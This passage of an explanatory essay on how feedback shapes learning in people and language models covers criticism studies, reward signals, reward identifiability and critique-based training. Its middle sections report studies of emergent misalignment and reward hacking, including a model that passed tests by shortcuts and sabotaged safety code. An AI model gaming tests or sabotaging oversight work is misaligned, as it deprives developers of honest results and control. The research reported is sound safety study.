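|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without added features | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| With instructions for improving | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

With a fixed-effect model, adding instructions to criticism makes a large difference, and people who received both were more motivated than people who received praise. With a random-effects model, the advantage over neutral feedback nearly disappears, and the differences between kinds of criticism are no longer statistically significant. The random-effects results are more reliable here because each estimate for criticism with instructions comes from only six samples, and the results vary widely between them. The random-effects differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't establish it.

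Another result that would fit Butler's experiment has the same problem. Criticism that compared people with others lowered motivation and criticism that compared them with a fixed standard raised it, but only in the fixed-effect model. Feedback that acknowledged people's feelings or offered them choices did not appear to do better than ordinary criticism, although only a handful of samples tested this.

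These studies all took place in laboratories, which also limits what they can show. The experimenters decided in advance whom to criticize, regardless of how people performed, so the instructions that came with the criticism could not address real mistakes. A teacher's instructions could be more useful, and so could do more to make criticism bearable.

### What self-level feedback could mean for a model

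A language model is not known to have self-esteem to protect, and in reinforcement learning the reward does not appear in the text the model reads. The mechanism in Kluger and DeNisi's theory therefore has no obvious counterpart in a model's training.

A model has a default character in the limited sense that it behaves in recognizable ways across very different requests. It may be polite, cautious or willing to lie whether the subject is cooking or code. Training on one kind of task may or may not change this default. A training signal that changes it would be the nearest equivalent of feedback about the learner.

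Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that a narrow signal can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

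This spread from a narrow behavior to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. The model still refused many harmful requests that a model trained to comply with them would accept, so the effect was not just a loss of safeguards. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

In a second comparison, which matters more for feedback, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Both models had learned from the same answers, which betrayed the user in the original examples and helped the user in the modified ones.

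In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They compared its internal activity before and after such fine-tuning, using a technique that breaks the activity into separate patterns. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text in the voice of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They also reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

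This is good evidence that narrow training can work by making a kind of character from the model's pretraining text more active. It does not show that the model has beliefs about itself, because a pattern that produces a villain's lines could have the same effect on the output without anything resembling a self-image.

### When one sentence changes the lesson

Those models learned by imitation. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread after reinforcement learning, where the training signal was little more than pass or fail. They gave a model information about ways to pass programming tests without doing the work, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such shortcuts were possible. The model learned to take the shortcuts, which earned the same reward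 as honest solutions when they passed the tests.

The model's behavior then got worse on tasks where nobody had rewarded misconduct. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

The researchers then repeated the training but added one line to the instructions, in effect telling the model that shortcuts were acceptable in these tasks. The model took them just as often, in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment outside these tasks fell by 75–90%.

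This technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it on fine-tuned models in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the models with a short instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested them without it. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered in English but still used capitals. The method also greatly reduced the broad misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that an instruction generally works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behavior before training.

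A small calculation shows why such an instruction could matter. Suppose a model's training text makes it 99% likely that an answer comes from a helpful assistant and 1% likely that it comes from a malicious one. A helpful assistant inserts an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of a malicious assistant is

0.01 × 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

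After a second flawed answer, the probability is about 96%. Suppose instead that the user asked for the flaw, and both kinds of assistant would supply it 90% of the time. A flawed answer then doesn't help tell them apart, and the probability stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't actually perform this calculation, but it tends to have a similar effect. When the instructions ask for a flawed answer, the model already assigns a high probability to one and incurs only a small penalty on it, so training tends to change the model's general behavior less.

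The same results may also have come about because the model learned to misbehave when the line is present and behave well when it is absent. If so, tests that leave the line out would make the training look safer than it is, because a user's request that resembles the line could bring the misbehavior back. Both explanations could be partly true. The technique also leaves the shortcuts in place, so a developer who wants honest solutions still has to stop rewarding dishonest ones.

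### The act and the agent

For people and models alike, a bare verdict on a piece of work leaves unclear whether it is about the act or the agent. A pupil who gets a low mark may conclude "I started the search at the wrong value" or "I'm bad at this". A reward for a shortcut can make a model better at passing a certain kind of test, or more like an assistant that cheats. A few more words can favor the narrower lesson. These might be instructions for improving, for the pupil, or a line saying the shortcut is allowed, for the model. The added words affect what is learned rather than how fast, since Anthropic's model took the shortcuts almost every time with or without the line.

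The cause is different in models, though. Kluger and DeNisi explain the human results by attention and emotion, which take resources away from the task. Models with emergent misalignment learned their training task well and the damage appeared elsewhere, which that mechanism would not predict. Self-level feedback to people is also weak partly because it carries so little information, whereas the flawed code caused trouble because it carried too much, being evidence about who would write such code as well as about what to write.

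In their inoculation experiments, Tan and colleagues found that one effective instruction told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. In Hattie and Timperley's scheme, this is the crudest form of feedback about the self, and nobody would expect a pupil to benefit from hearing it before every exercise. Yet using it in training reduced the spread of bad behavior, because the instruction already accounted for the flawed answers and left less for training to change in the model's default character. The advice to keep feedback about the task and away from the learner therefore does not carry over to models unchanged. The effect on the model depended on whether the training text gave a reason for the behavior that did not also apply everywhere else.

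## How much a verdict of right or wrong can tell a learner

More detailed feedback can change what a learner ends up learning, as one added line did for Anthropic's model, or it can just help the learner reach the same result faster. A small puzzle with exact answers helps separate the two effects.

A panel has ten switches, each on or off, and one hidden setting of all ten opens a door. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at first. The learner tries a setting, the overseer responds, and the learner tries again until the door opens. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys problems like this, where the only way to learn is to test candidate solutions. The usual measure of difficulty is the average number of tries the best strategy needs, including the successful one.

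### Ten hidden switches

Suppose first that the overseer gives only a verdict of right or wrong. A setting with nine of the ten switches correct gets the same "wrong" as a setting with none correct, so a failed try rules out only that setting. The learner can do no better than avoid repeats. The right setting is equally likely to turn up on any try from the first to the 1,024th, so the average is (1 + 1,024) / 2 = 512.5 tries. Each additional switch roughly doubles that average.

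Now suppose the overseer gives the number of wrong switches. The learner starts with every switch off, so the first count equals the number of switches that should be on. It then turns on switch 1. If the count falls, switch 1 belongs on, and if the count rises, the learner turns it off again. It tests switches 2 to 9 the same way. After ten tries it knows the correct settings of nine switches, and it can work out the tenth from the first count. It therefore gets every switch right by the eleventh try at the latest.

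Testing several switches at once is faster still. *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs* relates the puzzle to an old problem about finding light coins by weighing groups of coins, and gives a plan that identifies the setting of five switches in four tries. The learner tries all switches off, then only 4 and 5 on, then only 3 and 5, then only 2 and 5. Comparing each later count with the first shows how many switches in that pair should be on. If the number for any pair is 0 or 2, that settles switch 5 and then the others. If all three numbers are 1, either switch 5 should be on and switches 2 to 4 off, or the reverse, and the first count shows which. For ten switches, *Metric Dimension* (2019) reports that seven settings chosen in advance are enough, so the eighth try can always be right.

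With counts, the number of tries grows more slowly than the number of switches. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) points out that this version of the puzzle is the board game Mastermind with two colors, and that n switches take on the order of n / log n tries. With only a verdict of right or wrong, 1,000 switches would take a number of tries that is 301 digits long.

Finally, suppose the overseer lists which switches are set wrong. The learner tries any setting, flips the switches on the list, and is right by the second try. This works because a switch has only two positions, so if one is wrong, the other is right. If the panel had dials with ten positions instead, the list would leave nine possible positions for each dial on it.

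### The information in one verdict

Information theory explains these gaps. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one setting out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, because ten such answers halve the possibilities ten times. If the learner passes with probability p, a verdict contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

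bits, a quantity called its entropy. At a pass rate of 50% this is exactly 1 bit, the most a bare verdict can contain. At 10% it is about 0.47 bits, and at 1% about 0.08.

Verdicts carry little information at low pass rates because the learner could have predicted nearly all of them. At a pass rate of 1%, a "wrong" carries −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.014 bits and a "right" carries −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits, but a "right" comes only once in a hundred tries, so the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits. The formula is symmetric, so the average is the same at a 99% pass rate, but a learner who passes that often has less left to learn.

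| Feedback on the first try | Possible responses | Average information | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 2 | 0.011 bits | 512.5 on average |
| Number of wrong switches | 11 | 2.7 bits | At most 11, or 8 with the best plan |
| List of wrong switches | 1,024 | 10 bits | At most 2 |

Training can get stuck when all of a model's answers are judged wrong. In GRPO, a model that answers correctly 1% of the time gets no correct answer in 95% of groups of five, and it learns nothing from those groups. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compares two kinds of reward on a task of sorting words into categories. When only exact matches were rewarded, the model's reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts. The model improved steadily when the reward instead measured how close its answers were in meaning to a parent model's answers.

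A verdict gives a large model even less information per token when its attempts are long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, estimates that a model gets about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A reasoning task may take more than 10,000 tokens and end in a verdict that provides at most 1 bit, and a long software task may take a million tokens. By these estimates, reinforcement learning offers the model tens of thousands to millions of times less information per token than pretraining.

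But reinforcement learning on bare verdicts works very well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that it often brings strong gains in as few as ten training steps. The paper's explanation, which its author calls speculative, is that nearly everything in a verdict concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with any particular task. The Oxford AIGI essay similarly notes that its figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth much more than others.

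The same post also cites as a puzzle the finding that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a signal on every token. This is weak evidence against measuring feedback by counting bits, because the model wrote those answers itself and the only new information in them is that they passed.

The learner's prior knowledge matters more. If someone has told the learner eight of the ten switches, only four settings remain. The learner then needs 2.5 tries on average to find the right setting from bare verdicts, and the first verdict contains 0.81 bits instead of 0.011. A pretrained model is in a similar position on many tasks, because it can nearly do what the overseer wants and needs only a few more bits. According to the post, reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, so developers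 first train models on examples of similar work to raise the pass rate. This fits the finding in Töllner and colleagues' classroom trial that explanations were most helpful to pupils with little prior knowledge.

A score can also speed up early learning. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), a reward based on the share of tests a program passed led to faster early progress than a simple right-or-wrong verdict, but final performance was no higher. In the main comparison, only 97 training tasks were solvable with one reward but not the other.

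### Verdicts on parts of an attempt

An overseer who can't explain a mistake may still judge parts of an attempt separately. Suppose the overseer gives a separate verdict on each half of the panel. Each half has only 32 settings, and the learner can search both at once, keeping whichever half it solves first.

| Verdicts per try | Switches each one covers | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 512.5 |
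| 2 | 5 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 |

The second verdict saves about 490 tries, and the next three together save about 18. So most of the benefit of locating mistakes can come from locating them roughly.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove a related result for tasks with many steps. They divide each attempt into m equal segments, and the learner gets a thumbs up or down on each. The higher a segment's total reward, the more likely the thumbs up. They measure regret, which is the total reward a learner loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Their bound on regret contains the factor

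e^(H·r / 2m)

where H is the number of steps and r is the largest reward a step can have. With ten steps and r = 1, this factor is about 148 for one verdict per attempt, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential dependence. When a segment is long, its total reward can be so high or so low that the verdict is nearly always the same, whatever the learner changes. This is again the problem of the predictable verdict.

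When the learner instead gets the sum of the rewards in each segment, dividing the attempt into more segments hardly helps. A sum keeps changing at the extremes, where a verdict flattens out, so the learner can compare sums across attempts to work out what each step contributed, much as it does with counts of wrong switches.

Two other theoretical results seem to conflict on whether feedback on each step is necessary, but they make different assumptions about where the attempts come from. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some problems are easy with a reward after every step but hard with a reward only at the end. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that feedback on outcomes is statistically no harder to learn from than feedback on steps, apart from factors that grow moderately with the length of the task. The second paper assumes a dataset that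 already covers the relevant situations well and includes the total reward of each attempt, whereas in the first the learner has to find good attempts itself. An overseer's detailed comments should therefore be most valuable where the model rarely finds good attempts on its own.

### A theory of learning from feedback in words

Comments in ordinary language are harder to measure in bits than counts or lists. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* by asking which possibilities a comment rules out.

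In this set-up, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward, which the learner never sees. The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each describing the problem in enough detail to determine the reward and the feedback for any action. For the panel, a hypothesis would be one of the 1,024 settings. The learner also has a verifier, which checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback and gives the hypothesis a penalty between 0 and 1 if it isn't.

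Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses heads and hears that it guessed right, it can rule out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses wrong and also hears that the coin seems to favor tails, it has reason to doubt 0.5.

The transfer eluder dimension measures the difficulty of a problem. It is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain, meaning that two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all earlier actions but predict different rewards for this one. "Transfer" refers to the step from feedback, which the learner sees, to reward, which it doesn't.

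Formally, let r_η(a) be the reward of action a under hypothesis η, and let ℓ(a, o, η) be the verifier's penalty for η after feedback o on action a. Action a is ε-transfer independent of earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if there are two hypotheses η and η′ such that

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²  and  |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε

Here E is the average over the feedback the learner would get if η′ were true, and ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty any hypothesis could then have. The left condition means that earlier feedback barely counts against η even if η′ is true. The right condition means that the two hypotheses disagree about the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ no smaller than ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

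For bare verdicts on the ten switches, the dimension is 1,023. As long as at least two settings remain untried, all of them fit every "wrong" so far, so the verdicts don't show which one opens the door. For a list of wrong switches, the dimension is 1, because only one setting fits the first list. Xu and colleagues prove that for L switches, the dimension is about 2^L with bare verdicts and 1 with lists.

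Their other example is a reasoning problem with L steps and |S| choices at each step. The right-hand column applies their order-of-magnitude formulas to ten dials with ten positions each.

| Feedback | Dimension, roughly | Ten dials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | \|S\|^L | 10 billion |
| Which step is the first mistake | \|S\| × L | 100 |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 10 |
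| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

Learning from feedback in words is exponentially faster here than learning from reward, because the feedback splits the problem into parts that the learner can solve one after another. Knowing where the first mistake is gives the largest gain, and the correction adds a smaller one. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward if it distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do. A comment that doesn't say whether the work was good may not meet that condition.

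Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that the feedback contradicts. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the most promising action. Leaving aside a factor for the size of the hypothesis set, its regret over T steps grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, so its average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

These guarantees depend on three assumptions. First, the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers. Second, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Third, and most importantly, the learner interprets the feedback correctly.

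Suppose the overseer lists the switches that are set wrong, but the learner thinks the list names the ones set right. It flips all the others, which were right, so all ten are now wrong. The overseer then lists all ten, and the learner concludes that it has finished. In the puzzle, the learner would discover its mistake when the door stayed closed, but in Xu and colleagues' set-up the learner never sees the reward. If the verifier's judgments are off by a small average amount Δ, their bound includes an extra term that grows with every step, at a rate proportional to √Δ. More feedback does not remove this error, because the learner misreads the new feedback too. A bare verdict of right or wrong is much harder to misread, although the learner improves more slowly with it.

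Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper. HELiX collected more reward than the same model prompted to reason once before each move, but used about four times as many tokens. In ten Battleship games that they checked by hand, the model's candidates included the true hypothesis in about 96% of steps. This supports the assumption that the candidates include the truth in a game with clear feedback such as "hit" or "miss", but reviewers' comments on an essay would be a harder test. Both methods received the same feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the words helped, as training experiments that compare verdicts with comments do. The theory also describes a learner that revises its guesses within a conversation, and a training procedure that changes weights may learn much less from the same words.

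### When more verdicts do not help

So far, a learner could solve every problem from verdicts of right or wrong alone, given enough tries. Now suppose that only nine switches control the door. Switch 10 turns on an alarm that rings at night, and the overseer wants it on. The learner makes all its tries during the day, and the overseer judges only whether the door opens.

Two settings now open the door, one with the alarm on and one with it off, and both always get the verdict "right". The learner still finds one of them, taking 256.5 tries on average if it notices that switch 10 makes no difference. But no number of further tries will show it which of the two the overseer wants.

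Bayes' rule shows why. If A and B are two rules that the learner might adopt, the odds between them after n verdicts are

odds after = odds before × P(v₁ | A) / P(v₁ | B) × … × P(vₙ | A) / P(vₙ | B)

where P(v | A) is the probability of verdict v if A is the rule the overseer has in mind. When the two rules agree on every case judged, every ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they started. What the learner does with switch 10 then depends on its prior tendencies.

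More attempts, more computing power or a better algorithm can therefore make up for slow learning, but an ambiguity remains until the learner gets feedback on a case where the rules give different answers, such as an attempt at night.

More specific feedback does not always resolve an ambiguity either. If the overseer lists the switches that keep the door closed, the learner finishes in two tries, but the list does not include switch 10. The sentence "Leave the alarm on" is shorter and would resolve the ambiguity. Detail helps only if it bears on the difference between the remaining rules. Even very long comments on the faulty program's speed or style would not reveal that it fails on negative numbers.

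In Xu and colleagues' framework, slow learning corresponds to a large but finite dimension. If two hypotheses predict the same feedback on every available action but different rewards for one of them, the dimension is infinite, because the learner can still be wrong about that action's reward however many times it tries the action. An infinite dimension is sometimes harmless. In one of their examples, the overseer names the best action and reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, which the learner can't work out but doesn't need.

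### What behavior and comparisons reveal about a reward

Researchers have proved in detail how much ambiguity remains when a learner infers a reward from what people do or prefer. Ng and Russell already noted the problem in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of an agent's aims from its behavior. Two people with different aims can behave identically, in which case no amount of observation can distinguish their aims.

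Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible even when a learner has unlimited data, for various kinds of data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Their main results assume that the learner knows how the data were generated.

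| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Behavior of an agent that always acts optimally | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| Behavior of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Exact scores for complete attempts | Potential shaping that leaves every total unchanged, and rewards for events that no attempt can reach |
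| Comparisons of complete attempts, with random errors | The same, and a constant added to every total |
| Comparisons of fragments of attempts, with random errors | Only rewards for impossible events |

Potential shaping moves reward between the steps of an attempt. It replaces the reward R for going from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is a discount, slightly below 1, on later rewards. Take an attempt with two steps that earn 0 and then 1, and let γ = 0.9. The total is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If Φ is 10 at the midpoint and 0 at the start and the end, the steps earn 9 and −9 instead, and the total is 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 again. An overseer who scores only complete attempts can't convey which of these rewards is the right one, although they disagree completely about which step was good.

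Comparing fragments removes this ambiguity because an overseer can judge the first step by itself. Judging smaller pieces can therefore change what a learner can find out, as well as speed up learning. But this result requires very flexible comparisons, including between a single step and no step at all.

Learning how much better one answer is than another from comparisons alone relies on the overseer making mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, people make fewer mistakes the further apart two answers are in value, so the learner can infer the size of the difference from how often they make mistakes. An overseer who never errs reveals only the order. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 10, or alternatively 0, 9 and 10. Error-free comparisons of the three answers are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether B is better than a coin flip between A and C. The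 coin flip is worth 5 on average, which is better than B in the first case and worse in the second. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern than the one assumed, the learner will get the sizes wrong even with unlimited data.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping never changes which behavior is best, so the reward of 9 and −9 has the same optimal behavior as the reward of 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they studied are enough to find optimal behavior in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are the exception, for the reason the coin flip illustrates.

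Two rewards that produce the same behavior in training can value an action differently when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to result X or result Y with equal probability during training. A reward of 10 for X and −10 for Y produces the same behavior as a reward of 0 for both, since both average 0. If the action always leads to X after deployment, it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's results change, a reward inferred from behavior alone can give that action any average value. The proof requires that the reward can depend on an action's result, and there is less ambiguity with simpler kinds of reward.

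Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Combining different kinds of data can also help, but only if they leave different ambiguities, and Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ones when the environment stays the same. A thousand more comparisons from familiar situations may therefore reduce the ambiguity less than a few from an unfamiliar one.

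*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers both ambiguity and another difficulty in inferring people's aims from their behavior. The learner needs a model of how people turn aims into actions, and every such model is partly wrong. Most models assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that they often don't. Learning the aims and the model together doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that preferring the simplest overall account always leaves degenerate solutions available, which fit the behavior but get the aims wrong.

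When the data can't single out one reward, a learner can avoid acting as if they had. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust approach that takes into account all the equally plausible rewards, which it calls the feasible set. Ordinary training doesn't do this. A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when the answer is unlike any that people compared, and no one can tell from the score whether the overseer's judgments or the model's prior tendencies determined it.

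## Training experiments that compare verdicts with explanations

Xu and colleagues' theory predicts that a learner learns much more efficiently when an overseer locates its mistakes, but it describes a learner that revises its guesses, not one whose weights change. Several research groups have compared language models trained with verdicts to models trained with explanations. Ideally, such an experiment would change only the feedback and keep the tasks, learner and training procedure the same. Most of these experiments change something else too, which makes some of the results harder to interpret.

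### Learning from revised answers

Song and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the learner and a much larger Qwen3 model as the critic. The obvious training method, rewarding both the first answer and the revised one, mostly taught the model to use critiques well. Its second answers improved, while its first answers usually gained little. But users normally want a good first answer, without having to write a critique.

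Their two methods, training on the revisions and training to predict the critiques, therefore aim to improve the first answer. The first method compares each revision with the average of the first answers, because comparing revisions only with one another can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose the critiques are so helpful that 95% of revised answers are right. All eight revisions in a group are then right about 66% of the time, in which case comparing them with one another gives each an advantage of zero. If two of the eight first answers were right, comparing with their average gives a correct revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, so the model keeps learning.

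The table shows how well the trained models did on their first answer, without a critique. Each figure is the share of questions answered correctly, except for story writing, which a model judge scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Critiques, both answers rewarded | Critiques, trained on revisions | Critiques, trained to predict them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
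| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, some people always lie, others always tell the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. With critiques, the model solved more than twice as many of these puzzles as with reward alone. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points.

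One possible reason is that the model already solved 38% of the MATH500 problems before training, so it had correct answers to learn from. This would fit the finding that explanations help pupils most when they know little. But the model solved almost none of the AIME problems, and critiques added only about 3 points there, or roughly one problem out of 30. Song and colleagues point instead to the similarity between the training and test questions, since the gains were largest where the two closely resembled each other, as they did for the puzzles.

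### Replacing the critique with a verdict

The reward-only model in the table never got a second attempt, so its results don't show how much the content of the critiques mattered. To test this, Song and colleagues kept the training on revisions but replaced every critique with either "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". The model that received only these verdicts did worse than the one that received critiques, on both first and second answers, on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500.

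The one exception came when training simply rewarded both answers. The model's first answers on Knights and Knaves were then about equally good whether it had received critiques or verdicts. That procedure does not train the model to give its revised answer when it sees only the original question, so the critique has little influence on the first answer. An overseer's detailed comments therefore do little to improve the model's later unaided work unless the procedure trains it to apply them without help.

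The experiment has an important confound. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, and its critiques could contain reasoning that the learner could not produce. Replacing the critiques with a verdict removed both the detail and the stronger model's help.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared three kinds of feedback. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, at which point it still failed all four attempts on 29% of the training questions. They then asked the model to revise these failed answers after telling it that the answer was wrong, telling it this and the correct final answer, or giving it a step-by-step critique.

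They then used the same kinds of feedback in training. Whenever all of a model's attempts at a question failed, the model revised them using the feedback and was trained on the original attempts and some of the revisions. The last two columns show average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Feedback | Failed questions repaired | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
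|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no revisions | – | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Bare verdict | 7.1% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Verdict and correct answer | 6.9% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

After training, explanations helped most, followed by correct answers and then verdicts, which is the same order found in studies of human learners. For repairing failed answers, however, the correct answer helped no more than the verdict. Knowing that a long calculation should have ended in 7/25 does not show which step went wrong.

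The differences are also much smaller after training than in the repair test. A critique let the model repair its answers to about eight times as many questions as a verdict did, but the trained models differed by only about 2 percentage points. This is partly because critiques only produce better answers to learn from, and the algorithm still has to make good use of them. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, adding critiques raised the Qwen2.5 model's average from 42.7% to 43.3%, selecting better revisions raised it to 44.0%, and giving extra weight to tokens to which the model had assigned low probability raised it to 47.1%.

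The comparison is also imperfect because the critic's own verdict determined the reward in the version with step-by-step critiques, while the other two versions checked the final answer against a reference. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own work, it averaged 68.1% after training, almost the same as in the main experiment, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on a stronger critic.

In a later test, reported in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this method left two smaller Qwen3 models about 2 points below where they had started, although ordinary GRPO improved both. The researchers were testing it as a rival to their own method and may not have found its best settings, but the result suggests that the method is fragile, at least for small models.

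Their own method has a larger teacher model score each token of a student model's answers. They found that wrong student solutions easily misled the teacher. On problems it could usually solve, the teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of a student's wrong solution. It often ended up with the student's wrong answer. Yet when they asked it to list the errors in such a solution, 73–81% of the errors it listed were real. So they had the teacher write a critique and the student rewrite its solution from the last error onward.

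In one training run for each variant, they then changed what the student saw during the rewrite:

| What the student saw | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| A general note that the solution contained errors | 53.1% |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% |

Without any rewriting, the student averaged 50.1%, so the correct answer alone was worse than no feedback, probably because the student learned to state an answer that its reasoning did not support. The general note did surprisingly well, but the researchers changed only one part of the method at a time, so the rewrite presumably still began just after the last error the teacher had found. If so, the student lost the explanation but kept the error's location, which provides most of the gain in Xu and colleagues' theory. The critique and the general note differed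 by only 0.6 points, about as much as results vary randomly between runs.

### Separate credit for each token

In ordinary GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used feedback to give each token its own. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization or SDPO, doesn't require the model to write a new answer. The model rereads its original answer with the feedback in view, and the algorithm records how much this changes the probability of each token:

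Aₜ = log [ P(token t | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token t | question, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose the feedback on the faulty program for finding the largest number in a list is that it returned 0 for the list −4, −2, −9. On rereading the program, the model might lower the probability of the 0 in line 2 from 0.90 to 0.09, which gives it an advantage of log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. At the same position, the word `numbers`, which would begin the correct line, might rise from 0.05 to 0.80, for an advantage of about +2.8. The probabilities of the loop and the return statement would hardly change, so their advantages would be close to zero. These numbers are invented, but Hübotter and colleagues show a real example in which a model given the comment "Don't include n" located its mistake in this way.

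Training then moves the model's probabilities toward those it had on rereading. The model acts as its own teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has seen the feedback. Training can become unstable because each change to the student also changes the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues therefore used a slowly changing average of the model's recent weights as the teacher. Training eventually broke down without such a safeguard.

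One experiment tested SDPO on 131 programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. When an attempt failed, the feedback was an error message or a failed test, plus a successful answer from the same group of attempts if there was one. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final result after a quarter as many attempts.

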